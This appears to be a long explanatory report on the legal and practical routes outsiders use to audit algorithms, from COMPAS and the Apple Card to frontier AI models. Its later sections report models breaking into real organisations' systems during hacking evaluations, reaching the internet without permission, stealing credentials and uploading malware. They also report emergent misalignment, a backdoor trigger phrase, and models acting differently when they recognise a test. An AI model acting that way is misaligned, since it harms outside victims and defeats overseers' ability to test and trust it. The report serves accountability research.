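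States have less power to demand records from banks with a national charter. In 2005 New York's attorney general asked several national banks for lending data after public mortgage records suggested racial gaps in interest rates. A banking association and the banks' federal regulator sued to stop him. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the US Supreme Court decided that a state can sue a national bank for breaking the state's fair lending law, but can't demand its records outside a lawsuit.

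A regulator's access doesn't extend to the public. New York law keeps bank examination records confidential unless the head of the state's Department of Financial Services decides that publishing them would serve the public. This helps explain why nobody outside the department can rerun the department's Apple Card regression.

Companies sometimes fight such demands. TikTok, X and Meta went to court over a request from Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, for data on how they moderate harmful content. *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom* (Hudson, 2026) reported on 30 October that they had lost in the High Court. The case was the first legal test of Ofcom's power to request data under the Online Safety Act.

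### Data protection law in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets national regulators enter the premises of private companies and public bodies, order them to hand over information, and fine them. But these powers apply only to personal data, and the regulator chooses which tips to pursue. In the childcare case, the Dutch authority reached its findings more than three years after its first tip.

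Individuals can also ask an organisation for the data it holds on them, as the Uber drivers did. If software alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice clarified this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

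Dun & Bradstreet argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court ruled that a company can't refuse on that ground alone. The company must give the disputed information to a regulator or judge, who weighs its interest against the individual's.

In the Dutch scandal, an honest explanation of how different data would have changed a non-Dutch parent's risk score would have mentioned citizenship. But the tax office could have argued that the right to such an explanation didn't apply, because its staff checked every application that the model selected. The Court of Justice weakened that kind of argument in the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, when it held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. It is less clear whether selection for a manual check affects a parent seriously enough for the right to apply.

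The right also covers only one person's result. To show that an algorithm treats a group worse, many people have to make requests and pool the answers.

### Courts and parliaments

A lawsuit can force the disclosure of files that would not be released voluntarily. When someone appeals against a public body in a Dutch court, that body must send the court all documents relevant to the case. This duty helped the parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, obtain internal tax office papers. However, the duty covers only the case at hand, and the public body makes the initial choice of which documents are relevant. It can also ask the court to withhold a document from the other side for weighty reasons.

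In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant records from the other, but a judge may dismiss the case before then if the complaint doesn't contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. That standard is hard to meet for people who suspect an algorithm of discrimination, because the facts they need are often in records they can't yet demand.

The Dutch constitution requires ministers to give members of parliament the information they request, unless this would conflict with the interests of the state. The committee that investigated the childcare scandal could also question witnesses under oath. This produced evidence about what ministers knew, which testing the model could not have revealed. Dutch law generally bars using such testimony in later court cases, so witnesses can speak more freely, but parents can't rely on it to win compensation.

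### Trade secrets and State v. Loomis

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) is the best-known US ruling on secret risk scores. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it and pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent.

The report prepared for Loomis's sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales: pretrial, general and violent reoffending. It also included a warning that risk scores should not determine the severity of a sentence. The judge cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to two consecutive terms totalling 11 years, six in confinement and five under supervision.

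Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued mainly that defendants have a constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he couldn't check the accuracy of a score whose formula was secret. He also objected that COMPAS scored him using data about groups and took his sex into account. His expert witness testified that the judge didn't know which population COMPAS had compared Loomis with.

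The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal 7 to 0, with two concurring opinions, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could see the scores and argue that they were wrong. He could also check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with them, such as the entry for 12 earlier arrests. The sentencing judge had seen the same copy as Loomis and had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

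The court did restrict how judges may use COMPAS. The scores can't determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community. Reports that contain the scores must also give the judge warnings, including that the developer has invoked secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors, and that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.

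ProPublica's analysis was one of those studies. The court cited it seven weeks after publication but said it was not endorsing any particular study. The analysis contributed to a warning that Wisconsin judges now have to read, though it did not get the formula disclosed.

The court's reasoning has a gap, because a defendant who checks the answers on a form may spot a wrong number of arrests but can't tell whether the software gives arrests the wrong weight. The court cited Northpointe's own guide for its account of what the scores depend on. Rudin and colleagues later found that the Broward scores did not fit the formula in the company's documentation, a discrepancy Loomis could not have found from his own report.

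The US Supreme Court declined to hear *Loomis v. Wisconsin* on 26 June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog. That left the Wisconsin decision standing but did not endorse it, and courts in other states are free to disagree.

Some courts have been less willing to accept secrecy. In Houston, teachers could lose their jobs over performance scores that a private company calculated with a secret formula. In 2017 a federal judge let their constitutional claim go forward because they had no meaningful way to check the scores. He did not expect the company to reveal its formula, since the school district could keep it secret by not using the scores to dismiss teachers. The two sides then settled.

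In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court went further and allowed a murder defendant's experts to examine the source code of DNA analysis software under a confidentiality order. The defendant was challenging the evidence before trial, when a judge must decide whether evidence from a scientific method is reliable enough for a jury to hear. Loomis had argued that COMPAS would fail such a test, but the Wisconsin court declined to consider the argument because the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing.

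Trade secrecy lets a company withhold a formula, but it doesn't generally stop outsiders from working out the formula from data they obtained lawfully. That is why Rudin and colleagues could try to reconstruct COMPAS from public records. But a contract can take that freedom away. Some software licences, for example, forbid customers to reverse engineer a product or publish test results.

### Terms of service and anti-hacking law

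The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to "exceed authorized access". Many websites ban fake accounts in their terms of service. If breaking those terms counted as unauthorised access, a researcher who created fake accounts for two invented job applicants to test for racial bias could go to prison.

A group of researchers planned to test hiring websites by creating fake employers and fake job seekers. In 2016 they sued the US government, arguing that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act violated their right to free speech. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington, D.C., held that merely breaking a website's terms of service is not a crime under the Act. The plan was therefore not criminal, so he dismissed the case as moot without ruling on free speech. His decision does not bind other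 courts.

The Supreme Court narrowed the law nationwide a year later. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant in Georgia had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not violated the Act, because he was allowed to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. The majority compared access to a gate that is either up or down, whatever the user's purpose.

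In a footnote to *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court left open whether only a technical barrier such as a password can close off access to a computer, or whether a contract or policy can too. A researcher who opens an account under a false name gets past a login page by breaking a rule about who may have an account. The decision makes a prosecution for this less likely but does not rule it out. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but a test for discrimination may not count as security research, and a later administration can change the policy.

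Neither decision protects a researcher from a claim for breach of contract. The data company hiQ won an appeals court ruling in 2022 that copying public LinkedIn profiles probably didn't violate the Act. Later that year a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by copying data and using fake profiles, and the dispute ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

### Facebook and the advertising researchers

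Platforms can also close researchers' accounts, which is quicker than suing them. Researchers at New York University studied political advertising on Facebook through a project called Ad Observatory. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the advertisements they saw and Facebook's explanations for targeting them. In October 2020 Facebook told the researchers to stop, and in August 2021 it closed their accounts.

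Facebook argued that the extension broke its rules against automated data collection and gathered information about people who had not installed it or agreed to take part. The company had reason to worry about outside researchers, because the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook data through an academic's app. Facebook also said that researchers could use its public library of political advertisements instead, and that an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required it to protect users' privacy.

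The researchers replied that the people who had not agreed were advertisers, whose names and advertisements were already public. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about users' friends. The researchers also argued that Facebook's library was no substitute because it omitted much of the targeting information they were trying to study.

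Two days after Facebook closed the accounts, an FTC official wrote to the company rejecting the suggestion that the order had required this. Facebook's general concern about browser extensions was reasonable, since they can read whatever a user sees, but the published code gave little support to its complaint about this one. No court ever decided who was right, and Facebook didn't need a ruling to cut the researchers off, because closing their accounts was enough.

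### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act now obliges the largest online platforms and search engines to give researchers data. It covers those used each month by more than 45 million people in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

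Researchers apply directly to the platform for data that are already public, such as posts and like counts. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes that platforms disagree about which data count as public. In another set of notes, Bruns reports that X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reported on 16 July that the Commission had accepted X's plan to comply and given the company six months to carry it out, so the deadline falls in January 2027. X is also trying to overturn the fine. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reported that the US government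 announced in September 2026 that it would join the case on X's side.

For data that aren't public, such as a user's history of personalised recommendations, researchers apply to a national regulator instead. The regulator in the country where the platform is based, usually Ireland, decides. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and show that they need the data to study a "systemic risk", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, for example by arguing that the request would expose trade secrets.

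One research team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. Two of its members had taken part in a trial of the procedure. According to the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), the Irish regulator replied on 19 February 2026 that the application failed on five of seven points. Among other things, the team had not proved its researchers' status or given enough detail about its commercial independence.

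National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September, Bruns reported that they had not yet approved any. Some delay is understandable in a new system that handles private data, but nearly a year after the portal opened, no researcher had received non-public data through it.

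Even if the system worked perfectly, it would not have helped in any of the five cases, because it doesn't cover hospitals, courts, banks, tax offices or face software sold to businesses. A newsroom such as ProPublica couldn't apply for non-public data either, because it is not a research organisation. The law is starting to cover more services, however, and in August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines.

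### The retreat from disparate impact

Recent changes to US discrimination law make federal agencies less likely to investigate a gap between groups, though they don't stop outsiders from measuring one. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

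The regulator of national banks stopped examining them for disparate impact that July. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Transportation Department rescinded a similar rule in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).

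The CFPB's change to the credit rules took effect on 21 July 2026, and two groups of plaintiffs are suing to reverse it. The first group, which includes the companies BLDS and SolasAI, sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026), the plaintiffs' work includes helping lenders detect and reduce bias in credit models. Lenders will presumably pay for less of this work if unintended bias is no longer unlawful. The second lawsuit, which Rouzer reported in October, is in a federal court in Massachusetts, so the two courts could reach different conclusions.

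The Washington plaintiffs didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues, according to a later article by Consumer Finance Monitor. The two sides will exchange written arguments until 12 January 2027, so the rule will almost certainly remain in force until then.

The dispute is over how to read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" sex, race and other traits. The CFPB argues that these words refer to a lender's reasons, not to the effects of its decisions. The old rule relied on the Act's legislative history, which indicated that Congress had wanted the ban to cover effects too. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, and thinks the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB because the Act lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's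 reading of an unclear law, so the CFPB's view won't decide the question by itself.

Other laws still cover unintended discrimination. The CFPB notes that the Fair Housing Act and state disparate-impact laws remain unchanged (KPMG, *CFPB Final Rules*, 2026). A mortgage lender can therefore still face a federal disparate-impact claim that a credit card company would not. On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general announced that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections (Smith, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, 2026).

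Lenders are now challenging the states too, with the Mortgage Bankers Association asking a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This objection has some merit if a lender can close a gap only by treating applicants differently by race, but much less if the lender can use a better measure, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they changed what the health score predicted without using race.

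Outsiders will also have less data on loans to small businesses. On 1 May 2026 the CFPB removed loan prices, the reasons for refusals and the more detailed categories of race and ethnicity from the information that lenders will have to report. It argued that reporting them would have made credit more expensive and harder to get. Without prices, nobody outside the lenders will be able to use these reports to check whether similar businesses pay different rates.

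### Which findings could outsiders lawfully repeat today?

ProPublica's study would be the easiest to repeat. Florida's records law still gives anyone access to records held by a sheriff's office, and the county's criminal records are also public. A new study would have the same limits as the old one, since the formula's weights are still secret.

Researchers could also repeat the health score study if they found a willing hospital. Changes in discrimination law don't affect an ethics board's power to approve the use of patient records. A gap in the scores would be less useful to someone suing a hospital under federal law, but the original researchers didn't need a lawsuit because the developer was working with them on a fix before they published.

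Repeating the Gender Shades test would still be lawful in most circumstances, provided that researchers used accounts in their own names and checked the terms of service. The obstacle is that IBM left the face recognition market in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw gender labels from its face software. Researchers could test products from companies that still sell gender labeling, but they could not find out whether IBM and Microsoft had kept their improvements.

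In the Netherlands, the data protection authority could still inspect the tax office and demand its scorecards. Parents are in a somewhat stronger position than before, because under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment an organisation cannot reject every request for an explanation by calling its model a secret. Enforcing the right to an explanation could still take years, and the tax office has continued to withhold other documents from parents.

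The Apple Card investigation would be the hardest to repeat. New York could still examine Goldman, but JPMorgan Chase agreed in January 2026 to take over the card, a transfer expected to take about two years. JPMorgan's bank has a national charter, so once it issues the card, New York's financial regulator won't be able to demand the underwriting data as it did from Goldman. The federal regulator that can demand the data no longer looks for disparate impact. New York's attorney general could still sue under state law and seek the data in court, but would first need enough evidence to bring a case, and a few couples' differing credit limits would probably not provide it.

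## Which of these routes work for frontier AI models?

Frontier models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, respond to almost any request, so outsiders have far more to test than with an algorithm that produces a single risk score. Since 2025, outsiders have tried most of the routes from the five cases on these models, with some success on products sold to the public. The routes work much less well for models that companies are still testing, several of which broke into real organisations' computers in 2026.

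### Counting Grok's images

The nearest equivalent to Gender Shades is to collect a model's outputs and count the harmful ones. In late December 2025, the social network X introduced a feature that let users edit photographs with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Many used it to undress the people pictured. Grok posted the results publicly on X, so outsiders could collect them without xAI's help.

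The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). CCDH sorted the sample using AI-assisted classification, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). It found 12,995 sexualised images, or 65% of the sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applied to all 4.6 million images, that rate gives an estimate of about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

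Chance could shift that total by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is less certain. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* gives it as 23,338, which corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample. Chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors could matter more. If the software wrongly put one image in 400 in this category, about half of those 100 images would be errors. Human checks would reduce such errors. In South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, a CCDH spokesperson described the sample as manually reviewed, which may mean that people checked what the software had flagged.

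CCDH's count of 3 million covers sexualised images whether or not the people in them objected. Its definition included people in swimwear, and Particle.news reports that the group did not examine the users' requests or the original photographs, or determine whether anyone had consented. But a separate count by *The New York Times* found at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 200,000 a day. CCDH's figure was 273,000 a day for women, men and children together, so the two counts are broadly consistent.

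X had restricted the feature by 14 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. CCDH published its count on 22 January, so the count did not prompt those restrictions. CCDH also found that X had failed to remove 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample by 15 January.

This method depends on public outputs. Most chatbots reply in private, and nobody outside xAI could count the images people made in Grok's separate app.

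### An experiment on a rented model

Customers can sometimes do more than send requests. OpenAI sells a fine-tuning service that lets them continue a model's training on their own examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used it to train GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would wish for.

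On eight selected questions, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the researchers used the same insecure code but had the user ask for it for a security class, so the flawed code alone was not the cause. The model seems to have learned something from the apparent intent to deceive.

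This is stronger evidence about cause than Buolamwini and Gebru could get from photographs, because the researchers controlled the training as well as the questions. They still couldn't see inside the model, as OpenAI's researchers could. OpenAI's paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect and identified patterns of internal activity that strengthened or weakened it.

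The 20% figure applies to a model that someone has trained on bad examples, not to ordinary ChatGPT. It shows a risk for companies that fine-tune models for their own use.

Access through a public interface can also end suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company suspended them for all customers to be sure of complying, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. The suspension was temporary, but it would have stopped any outside tests under way.

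### Patient records from Nairobi

Obermeyer and colleagues used a hospital's records to compare an algorithm's scores with patients' later health. The most similar study of a frontier model comes from Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. Its software used GPT-4o to read clinicians' notes during a visit and warn them of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the software across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics.

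Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found that clinicians with the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. There was no statistically significant difference in whether patients reported feeling better, so the study did not establish that the software improved their health.

OpenAI helped run the study, so it was not an outside audit. But Penda held the notes, the warnings and the patients' reports, and another clinic could do similar work without the developer. The method suits a narrow task such as diagnosis, where doctors can largely agree on what counts as a mistake. When someone asks a chatbot for medical advice at home, usually no operator has records of what happened next.

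### Chat logs in court and a leaked rulebook

People who complain about a chatbot often have the whole conversation, whereas the Apple Card complainants had only two credit limits to compare. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents found months of ChatGPT conversations on his phone. They sued OpenAI in August. According to their complaint, ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he had, and OpenAI's moderation software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

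OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and denied that it had caused his death. Both sides' counts could be correct. A log can prove what a model told one person, but not what that person would have done without the model.

Lawsuits also can't show how common conversations about suicide are, because the people whom ChatGPT helped have no reason to sue. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate doesn't show how often the model responded badly.

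A court can order a company to provide a larger sample. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI over copyright, and in November 2025 a judge ordered the company to give them 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A second judge upheld the order in January 2026. A sample of that size could reveal failures that occur only once in several million conversations. But the publishers received the sample to look for copied articles, and court rules prevent them from passing it to safety researchers.

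Leaks can reveal what a company meant to allow. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules, which permitted its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed those passages. Testing the chatbots' outputs could not have shown that staff had approved such replies, but the document doesn't show how often the chatbots gave them.

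State governments have started to sue as well. On 14 October 2026, a group of attorneys general accused OpenAI of misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). Attorneys general can demand internal documents that a bereaved family would struggle to get, but their claims are so far only allegations.

### Public records when officials use chatbots

Outsiders can use public records laws to obtain a model's conversations with public officials. In March 2025, *New Scientist* published ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, after a freedom of information request. Among other things, he had asked which podcasts he should appear on. Later that year, the reporter Nate Sanford obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from two cities in Washington state, Everett and Bellingham.

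Such logs record what officials asked and what the model replied, so a reader can check the replies for errors and compare them with the final document. They don't include the developer's own tests.

Records also exist only if the software keeps them. Draft One, from the police equipment company Axon, uses an OpenAI model to turn body-camera audio into a draft police report. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that Draft One did not keep the first draft. Once an officer had edited the text, nobody could tell which words came from the software. California then passed a law that requires police to keep first drafts, so a records request is more likely to produce one there than elsewhere.

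### Who noticed the 2026 break-ins?

AI companies test how well their models can hack by asking them to break into fictional targets, usually with the normal safeguards switched off. In 2026, models from at least four companies reached the internet during such tests and broke into real organisations' systems. The table shows who noticed first, as far as is known from published accounts.

| Developer of the model | Break-in | Who noticed first | When it became public |
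|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | The victim, Hugging Face | 16 July, though the source was unknown until 21 July |
| Anthropic, three incidents | April or later | Anthropic, in late July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, a fourth incident | January | Anthropic, in August | September |
| Google, three incidents | May | Unclear; an outside contractor notified developers in late July | 18 September |
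| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | August |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had detected an intrusion by an autonomous AI system but didn't know which model was behind it. The company suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, most of the activity came instead from a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

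OpenAI had seen warning signs before the victim did. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed AI agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. A security alert followed on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline and made repairs. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

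Although Hugging Face discovered the break-in, only OpenAI, which developed the models, could explain it. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI began to suspect its own models only on 20 July, while investigating a new alert. Its staff found stolen Hugging Face login details among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in.

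Hugging Face tried to use commercial frontier models to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events in its investigation, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. Other outsiders face the same problem. Hugging Face finished the work with a freely downloadable model on its own computers.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three break-ins within two days. The two victims Anthropic had reached by then had noticed nothing. In one incident, Claude had uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python code. The library's automatic scanner removed the package after about an hour, so an outsider's software detected part of that attack before Anthropic did, but it did not identify the source.

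Anthropic's own review missed a fourth break-in, from January. The company found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, before METR had examined them.

*The Wall Street Journal* broke the story of Google's incidents before Google confirmed them on 18 September, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). Irregular, the contractor that ran the tests, said it notified the relevant companies in late July. Anthropic had contacted Irregular on 27 July about its own incidents, so one company's review may have alerted the others, though this isn't in either account. Meta disclosed its incident itself, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*.

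The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported a different kind of incident on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

None of the published accounts describes a journalist or academic finding one of these break-ins by testing a public product, which is unsurprising because the models were running on private systems without their usual safeguards. The victims could have noticed the break-ins, but most apparently didn't.

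### The FTC's demands

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand records that victims and customers never see. Its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic became public on 30 September 2026 (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). An FTC spokesperson later confirmed that the agency had sent both companies subpoenas (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

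Curi reported that each demand ran to more than 50 pages. The agency requested documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. It also planned to question executives and send demands to other AI organisations, which would let it compare the companies' answers with other people's records. Such comparisons matter because a false answer can go uncorrected for a long time, as when the Dutch data protection authority waited almost two years for the tax office to correct one.

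The FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. It might find that a company advertised more safety than its internal records supported. That finding would concern the company's honesty and might not establish how dangerous the model is. The owner of a hacked server may not be a consumer of the company's products. The investigation also started after the incidents became public, as New York's inquiry into the Apple Card followed the tweets.

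Developers' own searches may uncover more. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents by late September, though the number doesn't show how serious the incidents were. Anthropic extended its own search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe as the four it had disclosed, but outsiders can't check that search.

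### What a risk score has that a chatbot lacks

COMPAS produced a score from 1 to 10, which ProPublica could compare with one later event, a new arrest. A chatbot may write software in one conversation and comfort a grieving person in the next, and no single outcome shows whether it did both well. Auditors therefore have to judge the answers themselves or have software do it. Betley and colleagues used another AI model to grade the answers in their study, so their 20% figure depends partly on how that model graded them.

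Frontier models also change faster than most audits. Anthropic's four incidents involved four different models within about half a year. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, a year after Betley and colleagues first published their results on it. Developers can still use a finding about an old model as a warning about the next one, but it doesn't establish that the new model has the same fault.

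Companies often use a model themselves, or give it to selected customers, before the public can try it. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* noted in mid-2026 that the most powerful internal models were not available to the public at any price, and predicted that public models would lag three to six months behind. The health score was a product already in use, but OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

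Some possible harms are too serious to wait for outcome data. Obermeyer and colleagues could study patients who had already become ill, but nobody would accept counting attacks as a test of whether a chatbot helps people make biological weapons. Evaluators use proxies instead, such as questions about the laboratory skills an attacker would need. As with the health score, a poor proxy can make the result misleading. A model could answer every question and still be little help to a beginner, or fail some and still provide the one step that a skilled attacker lacked.

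### What 10,000 clean trials leave open

Dangerous failures of a frontier model may be much rarer than the errors in Gender Shades, and rare failures are hard to rule out.

Suppose an outsider sends a model 10,000 requests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, and each trial is independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, or 0.03%. The outsider can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is no higher than 0.03%. (A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials.)

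Even a 0.03% failure rate would produce many failures in a popular chatbot, at 30,000 per 100 million conversations. The test can't distinguish that rate from zero.

In Anthropic's first review, the break-ins occurred in 6 of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. An auditor who picked 10,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 65% chance of finding none of the six. Four of the six came from the same exercise, so an auditor who left out that exercise would have been even more likely to miss the problem.

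Running more trials helps, but someone has to check the results. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, an outsider would need 3 million clean trials. If the model does fail once in a million times, and the outsider's grading software wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, those trials will produce about 3,000 false alarms and about 3 real failures. Anthropic faced this problem when it searched its 481 million transcripts. Its first filter flagged 9.2 million, which the company then had Claude examine more closely.

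The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones. Outsiders rarely know what millions of people ask a chatbot in private. They can find failures much faster by looking for requests that cause trouble, but then they can't calculate how often ordinary users will encounter those failures. And an attacker who learns of one such request can repeat it as often as the company allows.

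### Models that recognise a test

Even a very large test can mislead if the product behaves differently during it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University revealed the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars fitted with measuring equipment on ordinary roads. Volkswagen admitted the deception to regulators the following year.

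Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise emissions tests, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because tests often look artificial. If a new model misbehaves less often than its predecessor in the same test, but more often writes that it is being tested, it may be safer, or it may behave better only when its input looks like a test.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's replication of one break-in, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Such a test could therefore overstate the harm they would do to a real company, whereas Volkswagen's cars looked cleaner in the laboratory than they were.

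The model's own account of what it believed isn't conclusive. During the real incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. But when Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model usually continued its attack until the evidence was unmistakable. It also acknowledged possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. An outside auditor who interviews a model therefore has to allow for the chance that it answers outsiders differently.

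Anthropic itself had relied too much on the model's explanations. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. In September, after examining the models' internal activity and rerunning the episodes, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Its tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, and it said that designing tests that represent real use is an open research problem.

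Outsiders with only a customer account can't repeat that analysis, and a hidden trigger could conceal the harm from them. Betley and colleagues trained one version of GPT-4o to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. The model then gave hostile answers to other questions, but almost only when the phrase was present. An auditor who didn't know the phrase would probably have found nothing wrong.

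The closest equivalent of testing a Volkswagen on an ordinary road is to examine what a model has already produced for real users. CCDH could do this because Grok had posted its images publicly, but the publishers suing OpenAI needed a court order to examine private conversations.

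## How much access do outside evaluators of frontier models get, and should the law require more?

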